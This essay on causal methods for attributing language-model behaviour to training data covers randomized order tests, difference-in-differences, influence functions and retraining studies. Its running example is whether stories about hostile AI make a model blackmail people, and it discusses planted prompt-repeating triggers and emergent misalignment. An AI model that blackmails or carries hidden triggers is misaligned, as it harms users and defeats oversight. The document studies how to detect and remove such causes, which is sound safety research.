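If the suspect model is independent of the training run, the real training order is another random shuffle, and its correlation is equally likely to have any rank among those of the other shuffles. This holds whatever the documents contain, even if the suspect model trained on the same corpus in a different order. Document dates confounded the membership tests that misclassified old text as training data. Here, chance alone determines a document's position in the training order, so no property of the document can confound the correlation.

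The correlations are typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many sequences. A correlation of 0.01 has a *z*-score of about 1 with 10,000 sequences, but about 10 with a million, for a *p*-value near 10⁻²³. Subtracting each sequence's log-likelihood under an unrelated model removes much of the variation in how predictable texts are, which cut the number of queries needed by a factor of about ten. This worked best with models trained on nearly the same data in a different order.

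Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 models that others had fine-tuned from the Pythia and OLMo families. The *p*-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six. In the three clearest failures, fine-tuning had badly damaged a small model, raising its loss on the pretraining data from about 3 to between 4.5 and 5.6. The widely used 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model labeled as trained on deduplicated data instead matched the order of the original data, with a *p*-value of 10⁻⁶⁰, so its documentation is apparently wrong.

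Data order even leaves traces in the text a model writes. One test used three OLMo 2 models that differ only in the order of their midtraining data. It took 640 tokens written by one of the models and compared the text's likelihood under all three. The median *p*-value was 0.006 for the one-billion-parameter size and 0.001 for seven billion.

For data attribution, the result is reliable but narrow. It shows that the order of the documents affected the model, but it doesn't identify which documents mattered or change any behavior of interest. The *p*-value remains valid even when documents affect each other, because the null hypothesis is that the order had no effect on the suspect model at all, which excludes any effect of one document on another. Estimating the *size* of an effect requires stronger assumptions.

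The same logic could apply to a behavior such as blackmail, although none of these papers includes such an experiment. A developer could divide the last stage of training into 40 windows, randomly choose 20 to contain stories about hostile AI, and measure how much the blackmail rate changes during each window. Shuffling the window labels would give a valid *p*-value for the hypothesis that the stories have no effect. With 20 windows of each kind, the developer could detect a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. The size of the difference would be harder to interpret, because if the stories' effect faded slowly, the blackmail rate would fall during later windows and distort the comparison.

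### Difference-in-differences for memorization

Comparing training documents with held-out ones measures memorization only if the two groups are otherwise equally easy to predict. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) weakens this requirement with difference-in-differences, a method from economics.

Let *Ȳ_c* be the average log-likelihood of a group of documents at checkpoint *c*. For a batch that the model trained on at step *g*, the estimated effect at checkpoint *c* is

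τ̂ = [*Ȳ_c*(batch) − *Ȳ_g−1*(batch)] − [*Ȳ_c*(held-out) − *Ȳ_g−1*(held-out)],

where *g* − 1 is the checkpoint just before training on the batch. For example, suppose the batch's average rises from −2.50 to −2.30 nats per token, while the held-out average rises from −2.60 to −2.45. Comparing the two groups at the end gives an effect of 0.15. But the batch was already 0.10 easier to predict before the model trained on it. Its rise of 0.20 exceeds the held-out rise of 0.15 by 0.05, and that is the estimate.

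Subtracting a document's earlier likelihood from its later one cancels whatever makes the document permanently easy or hard to predict, much as subtracting one sibling's value from another's cancels the family term. The OLMo 2 twin study used a similar double subtraction, but compared two models instead of two points in time.

The main assumption, called parallel trends, is that if the model had not trained on the batch, the batch's likelihood would have changed by the same amount as the held-out documents' likelihood. This would fail if the batch contained more code than the held-out documents and the model was improving faster at code than at other text. Random shuffling makes the batches alike on average, so a failure is more likely to come from the held-out set, for instance if someone removed duplicates only from the training data. Documents scheduled for later in the same shuffle would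 be a safer control group because they differ from the batch only by chance, but few remain near the end of training.

A second assumption, that training on a batch has no effect before it happens, is hard to violate here.

Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They followed about 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones through 96 checkpoints. The immediate effect of training on a batch was largest early on and roughly followed the learning rate. But models forgot most of what they had memorized early, so by the end of the first pass through the data, the last batches had the largest remaining effects and many earlier ones had no detectable effect. Larger models memorized more and kept more of it. The pattern over time was similar enough across sizes that the pattern in the 410-million-parameter model predicted the pattern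 in the largest model.

The twin study, by contrast, found about the same final effect whether documents were inserted early or late in midtraining. The two results are compatible because the studies covered different parts of training. The twin study covered only about the last 1%, when the learning rate was falling. Lesci and colleagues covered the whole first pass and measured the result before Pythia's learning rate had finished falling.

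Randomized insertions support the recency effect. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the pretraining data of several models, randomly choosing how many copies of each text to include, from 0 to 256. A model that received all the copies in the first quarter of training had not memorized them by the end. A model that received them all in the last quarter memorized more than one that received them throughout training.

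Difference-in-differences estimates apply to one model, whereas the causal effect τ defined at the start averages over seeds. This is an advantage when the question is why an existing model can recite a passage.

### A cutoff in the tokenizer's vocabulary

Some choices in training resemble random assignment. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, builds its vocabulary by ranking possible tokens and keeping, for example, the first 32,000. A string ranked 31,990 gets its own token, while one ranked 32,010 is split into two. The two strings should be very similar in other respects, because the cutoff is arbitrary.

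Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, used this cutoff to measure how having its own token affects the probability that a model gives a string. Simply comparing strings inside and outside the vocabulary would be misleading, because frequent strings get tokens and models predict frequent strings better. The researchers instead fitted

*Y* = *f*(rank) + ψ*W* + *e*

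to strings in a window of 5,000 around the cutoff. *Y* is a string's average log-probability, *f* is a smooth function, and *W* is 1 if the string has its own token and 0 if not. The coefficient ψ measures the jump at the cutoff. Economists call this a regression discontinuity. It assumes that, without the difference in tokens, average log-probability would change smoothly with rank.

For a model with 57 million parameters, the jump was 2.88 nats, from −10.60 to −7.72. A string just inside the vocabulary was therefore more than 17 times as probable as it would have been without its own token. The jump fell to about 1 nat, or a factor of 2.7, at 850 million parameters. Estimates were unstable with windows narrower than 500 strings but stable with at least 1,000 on each side.

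Strictly speaking, ψ applies only at the cutoff. The most common words might gain more or less from having their own tokens than words near the cutoff do. Lesci and colleagues argue that the result probably extends beyond their window, because log-probability hardly changed with rank on either side of the cutoff.

Training corpora have similar cutoffs. Many developers score web pages for quality and discard those below a threshold, so pages just above and just below it should be nearly alike. Comparing how well a model predicts the two groups could therefore estimate the effect of including a page in training. The comparison would fail if the developer chose the threshold after looking at the results, or if pages above it also received some other treatment, such as extra repetitions. Like the other within-run designs, it needs a separate outcome for each document, so it can't be used to study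 an outcome measured for the model as a whole, such as its blackmail rate.

### Ten experiments in one run

Each of the larger comparisons in *Hubble* used one model to study several risks at once. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) took this further by running ten unrelated experiments in one pretraining run. They retrained the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 210 billion tokens and changed 3.7 billion of them, or 1.8%. The control was the original OLMo 2 model, which had the same data order and learning-rate schedule for the first 90,000 of 100,000 steps.

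In one experiment, the researchers added invented facts to the training data, such as facts about a government on Mars. A program measured the model's knowledge every 1,000 training steps and adjusted how often the facts appeared. In another, they replaced 0.09% of the data with synthetic arithmetic word problems, and the model became much better at solving such problems, including some that took more steps to solve than any in its training data. In a third, they planted a trigger that made the model repeat its prompt.

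Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies that had used separate training runs, and all five reproduced their qualitative findings. Leaked benchmark questions, for instance, raised scores by about 1 point when the data contained four copies of each, and by 19 points with 144 copies. General performance hardly changed: on 10,000 benchmark questions that none of the experiments used, the original model scored 55.5% and the altered one 55.2%.

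Inheritance also amounts to many experiments at once, but geneticists usually study one trait at a time, so they need many children to separate the effects of the different alleles on it. Bordt and Pawelczyk needed only one altered run because each of their experiments had its own outcome. For example, the planted trigger should affect how often the model repeats its prompt but not its arithmetic.

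Experiments that share a training run could change each other's results. Successful replication of earlier findings is some evidence that they don't, but only at the level of general conclusions. An experiment could reproduce an earlier finding even if another experiment had changed the size of its effect by a third.

### Why shared weights cause interference

Let *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ record which of *n* documents are in the training data, and let *Yᵢ* be the outcome for document *i*. König and colleagues write the assumption of no interference as

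*Yᵢ*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) = *Yᵢ*(*aᵢ*).

In words, the outcome for a document depends only on whether that document was included.

Taken literally, this is almost never true of a neural network. A training step on document *j* moves the weights against the gradient of its loss, ∇*Lⱼ*. If λ is the learning rate, one plain gradient step changes the loss on document *i* by approximately

−λ ∇*Lᵢ* · ∇*Lⱼ*.

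This is zero only if the two gradients are at right angles. Two documents in the same language share grammar and vocabulary, so training on one will usually change the loss on the other at least slightly. The practical question is how large these effects are and how they are distributed.

Siblings who affect each other pose the same problem in genetics, where comparing them gives the direct effect δ minus the sibling effect η. The formula carries over to documents. Suppose that including a document raises its own log-likelihood by δ and that of every other document by η. If a run includes *m* documents, then

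- each included document gains δ + η(*m* − 1), and
- each held-out document gains η*m*.

The difference is again δ − η, but the number of units can be much larger. A person has only a few siblings, while *m* can be in the thousands or millions.

Suppose δ is 0.02 nats, η is 0.000002 nats and *m* is 10,000. The comparison gives 0.019998 nats, so the bias is negligible. But the held-out documents have also gained 0.02 nats, as much as δ, and if all 10,000 documents were removed, each would lose about 0.04 nats. The within-run estimate is therefore correct for the effect of one document's own inclusion but is only half the effect of including the whole collection. Held-out documents in the OLMo 2 twin study shifted by about the same relative amount.

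Interference distorts the estimate more when it is concentrated. Suppose one group contains a story and the other contains its reprint. Training on the story makes the reprint nearly as predictable, so the difference between them is close to zero even though training had a large effect. Bordt and Pawelczyk removed every exact copy of 1,000 passages that the original model could recite, and a model trained on the altered data could still complete 74.4% of them word for word. Many of these were software licenses and other boilerplate, which exist in many slightly different versions. Grouping similar documents together helps only if researchers find all of them.

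Training on some questions can also lower a model's scores on the held-out ones. *Hubble* trained models on some of the questions from WinoGrande, a test in which a model fills in a blank using common sense. These models did worse on the other questions than models trained on none. Comparing the two groups of questions within one model would therefore exaggerate how much the leak had raised scores relative to a clean model. Randomly assigning questions makes the two groups alike, but doesn't prevent training on one group from affecting scores on the other.

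The effect of a document can also depend on what else is in the corpus. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022) reports that removing the 5,000 training examples most vulnerable to privacy attacks left a new set of examples almost as vulnerable. This happens because models memorize outliers, and once the most unusual examples are gone, others become the outliers. An estimate of how much a model memorizes a document may therefore become inaccurate once the developer acts on similar estimates for other documents.

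### When one run cannot reveal an effect

In some cases no analysis of a single run could work. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, studied tests in which an auditor flips a coin for each document to choose between two versions, trains once, and tries to guess the coin flips from the result. They prove that three obstacles can keep an auditor from learning as much this way as from many runs. An algorithm may expose only a few documents, expose documents only on rare occasions, or mix their effects together.

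Their example of the last obstacle is an algorithm that takes a list of zeros and ones and reports only whether the number of ones is odd. Changing any single entry changes the answer, so each entry has the largest effect possible. Yet someone who sees the answer but doesn't know the other entries can only guess at random whether a given entry is zero or one. An auditor who held the other entries fixed and ran the algorithm twice, once with a zero and once with a one, would find the effect.

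Training is unlikely to depend on whether a number is odd, but a model that learns a behavior only from two documents together presents a milder version of the same problem. Within one run, we can't tell what either document would have done alone. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) points out that an auditor can always avoid such interference by using multiple runs, and treats avoiding it as a principle of good design. Anyone limited to one run needs to know whether the interference is small enough to ignore.

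### What a dependence test can rule out

Bordt and Pawelczyk devised a test for this that doesn't require a full pretraining run. They call a set of experiments independent if the distribution of each experiment's outcome is the same whichever of the others are present. To check this, they trained a checkpoint of OLMo 2 for 100 more steps, with about 1% of the data coming from one experiment, and measured the outcomes of all the experiments. They repeated this for each experiment, then did a final run with the data from all of them together.

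In the table of results, the diagonal entries show how each experiment affects its own outcome, and the off-diagonal entries show how it affects the outcomes of the others. To check that the test could detect dependence, the researchers first applied it to ten standard benchmarks. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, raised scores on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points, and they found many other effects of this kind. They found none among their own experiments. The results were similar with a later checkpoint and with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters.

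This is good evidence that one experiment does not have large, fast effects on another's outcome, but much weaker evidence against several other kinds of interference.

The test could easily miss small effects. To estimate the noise, Bordt and Pawelczyk took 20 measurements during ordinary training and used the gap between the highest and lowest as the margin of error on each side. If the noise is normal, that margin averages about 3.7 standard deviations, almost twice the usual 1.96. A wide margin avoids false alarms, but it also makes it easier to find no effect, which is the result the researchers hoped for.

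The test also misses slow effects. Replacing 1% of the data for 100 steps adds about 2 million tokens of experimental text, whereas the full run included 3.7 billion such tokens over 100,000 steps. And the test only works for experiments that insert text, so Bordt and Pawelczyk had to leave out the one that removed memorized passages. Removing text for 100 steps does nothing to a model that has already trained on it many times.

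The off-diagonal entries also differ slightly from what the definition of independence requires, because they measure experiment B's effect on outcome A when experiment A is *absent*. If the data from A and B produced a behavior only in combination, both entries would be zero. Only the final run, with all the experiments inserted together, could reveal this interaction, and there the effects of several experiments might cancel out.

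*Hubble* checks some of these points more directly. Wei and colleagues pretrained three more one-billion-parameter models, each with only one of the three types of inserted text: copyrighted-style passages, personal information or test questions. On the measurements for its own type, each model matched the one trained with all three. These were full pretraining runs, so slow effects had time to appear. But the comparison uses averages for whole types of text, and the WinoGrande result shows that texts of the same type can interfere with each other even when there is little interference between types.

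Both studies also chose outcomes closely tied to particular inserted texts. Bordt and Pawelczyk warn against combining experiments that target similar behaviors or change a large share of the data. Testing hostile-AI stories, essays on AI risk and documents about Claude's character in one run would combine experiments that target similar behaviors, because all three could change the blackmail rate.

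### When interference is the effect of interest

A developer could get many separate outcomes for the blackmail question from one training run by inventing 200 AI systems with distinctive names. For each name, the developer would flip a coin to decide whether the corpus contains stories in which that AI behaves badly or no stories about it at all. After training, the developer would ask the model to play each of the 200 AIs in the same test scenarios. With about 100 names in each group, one run could detect a difference between the groups of 0.4 times the standard deviation across names.

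Suppose the model blackmails in 30% of scenarios when playing an AI from the stories and in 20% when playing an AI that appears in none of them. The within-run estimate is then 10 points. But if a model trained without any of the stories blackmails in 15% of scenarios under every name, the stories have also raised the rate by 5 points for AIs that never appear in them.

The claim about Claude concerns those 5 points. According to that claim, a model learned how to behave from stories about *other* AIs, so Claude corresponds to a name without stories. Comparing names within a run subtracts out this effect. To measure it, the developer needs to train without the stories as well, using enough seeds with and without them to distinguish 5 points from noise.

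## Influence scores as candidates for experimental tests

A developer who wants to retrain without some documents first has to choose which ones to leave out. People already suspect stories about hostile AI, but a corpus of several hundred million documents contains many other candidates. Geneticists scan the whole genome with a GWAS and then study the strongest associations. Influence scores could serve as a similar scan of a corpus, because computing them takes roughly one extra pass through the data instead of one training run per document. However, the scores are only predictions, and their errors differ from those of a GWAS.

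### The formula

Suppose a model's weights θ minimize the average loss over *N* training documents. Now give one document *z* a little extra weight ε, so that training minimizes

(1/*N*) Σ *L*(*zᵢ*, θ) + ε*L*(*z*, θ).

The best weights move slightly, and any behavior *f* that depends on them changes too. The influence of *z* on *f* is the rate of that change at ε = 0:

*I*(*z*, *f*) = −∇*f*(θ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ).

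*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) gives the standard derivation. At the new minimum, the gradient of the whole expression must be zero. Approximating that gradient linearly around the old weights gives a weight change of −ε*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*, θ). Multiplying this by ∇*f* gives the change in behavior.

The last term, ∇*L*(*z*, θ), is the direction in which the loss on the document rises fastest. Counting the document more heavily in training moves the model the opposite way, hence the minus sign. *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Its inverse makes the movement larger in directions where the loss is nearly flat, because the rest of the corpus barely constrains the weights there. The first term, ∇*f*(θ), describes how the behavior changes with each weight. It exists only if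 *f* changes smoothly, so a developer would use the log-probability of a blackmailing reply instead of counting how many replies contain blackmail.

A model with a single weight, θ, illustrates the formula. Its training data are the numbers 2, 4 and 12, and the loss on each is half the squared distance from θ. The best θ is the mean, 6, and *H* is 1. If *f* is θ itself, the influence of the 12 is −1 × 1 × (6 − 12) = 6. Removing a point means setting ε to −1/*N*, here −1/3, so the formula predicts that θ will fall by 2, to 4. It actually falls to 3, the mean of the remaining two numbers. The formula is exact for a tiny change in a data point's weight, but removing one of only three points is a large change. With a million points, the error in this example would be negligible.

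### Reweighting a finished model

More data doesn't fix the formula for a neural network. As Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, point out, developers rarely train a network all the way to a minimum, and its loss often has flat or downward-curving directions, in which case the derivation fails. A common remedy, which Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, also use, is to replace *H* with

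*G*ᵀ*G* + λ*I*,

where each row of *G* is the gradient for one training document, *I* is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number that makes the whole matrix invertible.

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) shows that the modified formula approximates the proximal Bregman response function rather than the effect of leave-one-out retraining. This function describes how the finished model would change if someone adjusted it to predict one document slightly worse, with penalties for moving the weights and for changing its other predictions. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses the same target for large models.

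For a hostile-AI story, the formula therefore estimates how blackmail would change if the finished model partly unlearned the story and otherwise stayed much the same. Retraining without the story shows how a model that had never trained on it would behave. The two results could be very different if the story mattered early in training, for example by pushing the run into one of two clusters of outcomes. They could also agree but both be misleading if the training data contains a redundant copy of the story, because reweighting or removing only one copy changes little.

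An influence score is computed from the gradients of one model rather than from a correlation across models. Population stratification therefore doesn't affect it directly. Developer A's fine-tuning habits can't make A's archive of stories seem to cause the behavior, as they did in the comparison of A's models with B's. Two unrelated documents that always enter a corpus together aren't a problem either, because each has its own gradient. The main sources of error are the approximations above, similarities in wording that have little to do with the behavior, and reliance on a single run.

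### The linear datamodeling score

The usual way to test influence scores against retrained models is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, each leaving out the same share, such as 1%.
2. Train a model on each subset and measure *f*.
3. Predict each result by adding up the estimated effects of removing the documents left out.
4. Rank the subsets by predicted result and by actual result, and compute the correlation between the two rankings.

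With *n* subsets and no ties, this rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*dᵢ*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)],

where *dᵢ* is the difference between subset *i*'s two ranks. If there are four subsets and the prediction has only the middle two in the wrong order, ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Researchers usually average the result over many test questions.

LDS compares only the order of the predicted and actual results, so a method can score perfectly and still predict effects a thousand times too large. The subsets are also random, so each leaves out nearly the same share of any large category. A method could predict the results of such cuts very well and still fail badly at predicting the effect of removing every AI story.

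### Fixing the randomness of the run

Seed noise limits the LDS of any method that predicts from the data alone. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) removes that noise by fixing the initial weights, the data order and every other random choice, so it estimates how this particular run would have turned out with different data. It computes the influence exactly, without a Hessian or the assumption that training reached a minimum. It works backward from the finished model through every training step, adding up how each document's weight affected the result.

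For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96 in tests that removed random 1% subsets of the training data, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, it reached 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than chance. Accuracy fell as the subsets grew because MAGIC extrapolates linearly.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reports another test of MAGIC, with 300 retrained models for each size of cut. On a similar image classifier, the LDS was 0.91 for 1% cuts and 0.78 for 5% cuts. For the fine-tuning of a small language model, it was above 0.99 for both. These results are very good evidence that a sum of individual influences can predict the effect of a small random cut when nothing else changes, but they don't show that the same influences hold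 under another seed. Ilyas and Engstrom note that averaging over several seeds would give the expected effect, which is the τ defined at the start.

The main drawback is that each test question needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues reduced the total compute by measuring combinations of questions, but with 100 passes for 500 questions, the LDS fell to 0.45 for the image classifier and 0.55 for the language model.

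Blackmail is an easier case in this respect. A developer could average the log-probabilities of the misaligned replies over all test scenarios, which gives one *f* and requires one pass. For a run the size of those by Tice and colleagues, the pass would take 60,000 to 100,000 H100 hours per seed. But MAGIC also requires smooth training, in which a small change in a document's weight causes only a small, predictable change in the result. Many standard recipes need adjustment to meet that condition. These tests also covered only small image classifiers and the fine-tuning of language models.

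### Influential documents may not look relevant

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, applied influence scores to a full pretraining corpus. Their method, TrackStar, compresses each document's gradient to 65,536 numbers, corrects it with an approximate Hessian and scales it to a length of one. The influence score is the cosine of the angle between a document's gradient and the test question's. Without the scaling, long, irrelevant passages fill the top of the list because they tend to have large gradients.

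The team trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 365 million web passages and looked for the sources of about 5,400 facts. They compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard keyword search that does not use the model. BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact. Its mean reciprocal rank, which would be 1 if such a passage always came first, was 0.687, against 0.338 for TrackStar. But TrackStar's passages had more effect on the model. One extra training step on a passage from TrackStar's top ten raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for BM25's.

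In a smaller search of Wikipedia sentences, even the sentences known to state the fact had less effect than TrackStar's choices (0.52 points against 0.90). Some of the influential passages supported a guess at the answer. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, one passage said the writer was born in Amsterdam. For a question about where a man named Alemayehu died, the top passage was about a different Alemayehu. This fits Nadkarni and colleagues' finding that models still got many facts right after the team removed the documents mentioning both the subject and the answer.

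The extra training step is a weaker test than retraining. Like the score it is meant to check, it measures how the finished model responds to a document's gradient. A passage that taught the model a fact early in training may now have almost no gradient, because the model already predicts it well. TrackStar could then rank that passage low even though the model would never have learned the fact without it.

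Sindlinger and colleagues tested this kind of attribution by first removing all sentences with a certain grammatical pattern, or all those about a certain fact. They trained models with and without those sentences to confirm that the sentences were the source of the ability. Then they checked whether influence scores for the full model pointed to them. On average, the high-scoring examples were relevant, but they didn't always contain the pattern or fact. The team warns that a document can score highly because it shares some other feature with the test question that tends to occur alongside the feature of interest. This is the closest thing here to linkage disequilibrium, although it operates within a single model.

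### Look-alike documents

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods on selecting training data, finding unsafe training examples and tracing facts. No method was best at all three tasks, and simpler techniques often did as well.

In the safety test, the team hid fewer than 100 unsafe conversations among 10,000 harmless ones. With Llama 3.1 8B, the gradient method LESS scored 0.63 on a measure where 1 means that every unsafe example ranks above every harmless one. When the harmless data also included polite refusals of harmful requests, its score dropped to 0.37. WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognize harmful conversations, scored 0.83 without the refusals and 0.82 with them. The gradient method's scores apparently depended more on the subject and style of a conversation than on whether the assistant had behaved well.

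The same mistake would be serious in a search for the causes of blackmail. A story in which an AI considers blackmail and refuses looks much like one in which it commits blackmail. But Tice and colleagues found that documents about well-behaved and misbehaving AIs generally have opposite effects, so a developer who removed both kinds might see no change.

Similar wording can also make a poor method look good. Earlier fact-tracing tests favored keyword search because the supporting documents used the same words as the questions. To counter this, Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the supporting documents, for example Microsoft with Google. With Llama 3.1 8B, gradient similarity then ranked 63% of the supporting documents in its top 50, compared with 31% for keyword search (BM25). But comparing the model's internal representations of the texts, without gradients, also found 63%.

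### Retraining on the selected documents

The most useful check is to remove the documents that a method selects and train again. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) did this for emergent misalignment. To reduce the effect of wording, it replaced the usual *f*, the loss on one test reply, with a measure of how strongly the model's internal activity points in a direction associated with a trait such as "evil". In one example, a violent reply about revenge also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions linked it to training data about legal terms and tax relief, while the new method linked it to data about criminality and conspiracy theories.

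The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad, with content such as wrong medical advice or insecure code. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining made the model less evil in every case, as rated by another language model, and Concept Influence did this better than ordinary influence functions. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could make the model more evil than training on the full dataset. These results are good causal evidence about the selected groups. But the search was fairly easy because half of each dataset was bad by design. In a pretraining corpus, the causes of blackmail might make up only one document in ten thousand, so even a low false alarm rate would produce far more false alarms than real causes.

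The team also tried real fine-tuning conversations. Training on the 5% that a faster method ranked safest gave an evil score of 0.8 instead of 2.3, with the same score for following instructions. The base model had scored only about 0.5, so training on any smaller set might have kept the score low. Tests on random selections of the same size are needed to tell whether the ranking or the smaller amount of data made the difference.

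Chen, Luo and Pan tested influence scores in pretraining by studying induction heads, parts of a language model that help it continue a repeated sequence, in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Within the stretch of training where these heads form, they removed or duplicated up to about 10% of the samples, choosing those with the highest influence. Removing these samples delayed the heads' formation and duplicating them sped it up, while doing the same to random samples as a control had little effect. The influential samples were often repetitive text such as XML and LaTeX code.

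A random sample would contain less repetition than the samples chosen by influence, so the team added a stricter control for the duplication experiment. The control samples matched the chosen ones in repeated word sequences, subject area and other features. The samples chosen by influence still had the larger effect, so the scores contained information beyond those features.

Even so, removing or duplicating the influential samples mainly changed when the heads formed, and they eventually reached similar strength either way. A test of blackmail that measured the model halfway through training could therefore mistake a delay for a lasting effect. The team also kept Pythia's original seeds and data order for the retraining, which makes the comparison clean but leaves open how much the results depend on that one run.

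### Searching through a billion documents

For a billion documents, the rule behind the genome-wide threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ gives a threshold of 0.05 / 10⁹ = 5 × 10⁻¹¹. The required *z*-score rises only from 5.45 to 6.57. Suppose a developer includes each document in a random half of the runs and wants an 80% chance of detecting an effect of one standard deviation. The developer would need the following numbers of runs.

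| Documents tested | *p*-value threshold | Runs with the document, and as many without |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 16 |
| 1 million | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 79 |
| 1 billion | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 110 |

So a billion tests need only about seven times as many runs as one test. Small effects are a much bigger problem than the number of tests. For an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, the last figure becomes 11,000. The threshold is also stricter than necessary when many documents are near-copies, because their tests are not independent.

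An influence score has no *p*-value, so a developer can't apply the threshold to it directly. Ranking a billion documents always produces a top thousand, even if none of them matters. If the scores were normally distributed noise, the largest would still be about six standard deviations above the mean. Real scores are more uneven. In the study by Chen, Luo and Pan, the top 10% of samples accounted for up to half of the total influence. A high score is therefore a reason to test a document, but by itself it is weak evidence that the document matters.

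### The winner's curse

Selecting the largest results also exaggerates them, a bias that geneticists call the winner's curse. Suppose a variant's real effect gives an average *z*-score of 4. The *z*-score passes the GWAS threshold of 5.45 only when chance raises it far enough, which happens about 7% of the time. In those cases it averages about 5.9, so the published effect is nearly 50% too large.

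The solution is to estimate the effect again in people who were not in the first study. Because the new sample was not used to select the variant, its errors are as likely to be negative as positive. The threshold can also be much less strict. If the first study leaves 20 candidates, the second can use a threshold of 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. The variant above would pass it 84% of the time in a sample of the same size.

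A second sample doesn't help if it has the same bias as the first, as the research on height showed. Recomputing influence scores under a new seed is therefore only a partial replication. It would reveal documents that scored highly by accident in one run, but a document that scored highly only because its wording resembles the test scenarios would probably score highly under every seed. To catch that error, the developer has to change the data and retrain.

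### A two-stage study

None of these papers both screens a whole pretraining corpus with influence scores and replicates the findings in new training runs, so the following is a sketch of how one might test what causes a model to blackmail.

In the first stage, the developer sets aside half of the test scenarios and uses the rest to score every document, ideally with models from several seeds. Scoring every document looks feasible. TrackStar covered 365 million passages, though its stored gradients took up 87 terabytes. Li, Le and colleagues scored 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for a model with 70 billion parameters and stored far less per example.

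The developer then sorts the highest-scoring documents into perhaps ten groups, keeping stories in which the AI behaves well apart from those in which it behaves badly. Each group should include every near-copy in the corpus, whatever its score. Hostile-AI stories should be one of the groups even if they score low, because the hypothesis under test is about them and redundant documents tend to score low. For this question, the screen is most useful for finding rival causes that nobody had listed, such as office dramas in which employees threaten to expose their bosses.

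Each group needs a matched random group with the same amount of text and a similar mix of sources, dates and difficulty. The choice of comparison group determines what the study can show. Comparing high-scoring AI stories with randomly chosen AI stories tests whether the scores add information beyond the topic, while comparing them with random fiction about other subjects tests whether the topic matters.

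The second stage uses fresh runs with new seeds. In each run, the developer flips a coin for each of the ten comparisons to decide whether to remove the candidate group or its matched group, then replaces the removed group with the same ordinary text in either case. Every run contributes to all ten comparisons. With a threshold of 0.05 / 10 = 0.005, detecting an effect of one standard deviation with 80% probability requires about 27 runs on each side, or 54 in total. At the compute Tice and colleagues used, full pretraining for these runs would take about 1.1 million H100 hours. Branching before midtraining would reduce this to about 98,000 hours, but would test only the documents' effects late in training.

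The developer measures the finished models on the scenarios set aside at the start and reports only the effects estimated in these runs, because the first-stage scores are subject to the winner's curse. If a group passes, the next experiment can divide it into smaller groups, much as fine-mapping narrows a region of the genome.

A group that fails the test may still matter. If blackmail rates varied between seeds by 3.4 percentage points, as refusals did in the study of 25 corpora, the 54 runs would detect a 2-point effect only about a quarter of the time. The screen could also have missed important documents. To check, the developer could give one of the ten places to AI-related documents with low scores and match them with ordinary web text. If removing those documents also changed the blackmail rate, the scores would be a poor guide to which documents to test.

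## Which route an effect takes, and whether it carries over to other models

Even if new training runs confirm that removing a group of documents lowers a model's blackmail rate, the developer still doesn't know what the documents taught the model that led to blackmail, or whether removing them would help the next model. Geneticists have the same two problems. They use Mendelian randomization to test whether a variant affects one trait by way of another, and they have long experience with results that hold in one population but not in others.

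### Mendelian randomization

People with a high body mass index (BMI) are more likely to have diabetes, but they also differ from other people in diet, income and much else. Mendelian randomization tries to avoid this confounding by comparing people who inherited different alleles, since neither diet nor income can change which alleles a person inherits. Some alleles raise BMI, so if a higher BMI causes diabetes, people with those alleles should have diabetes more often.

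Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mendelian Randomization Methods for Causal Inference*, list three assumptions behind the method:

1. Relevance: the variant is associated with the exposure, meaning the trait that might be a cause (here BMI).
2. Independence: the variant is not associated with anything that confounds the exposure and the outcome.
3. Exclusion: the variant affects the outcome only through the exposure.

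Let *Z* be 1 for people with the allele and 0 for people without it, *D* the exposure and *Y* the outcome. The estimated effect of the exposure is the ratio

(E[*Y* | *Z* = 1] − E[*Y* | *Z* = 0]) / (E[*D* | *Z* = 1] − E[*D* | *Z* = 0]).

If people with the allele have a BMI 0.5 units higher and a diabetes rate 0.4 percentage points higher, the estimate is 0.8 points per unit of BMI.

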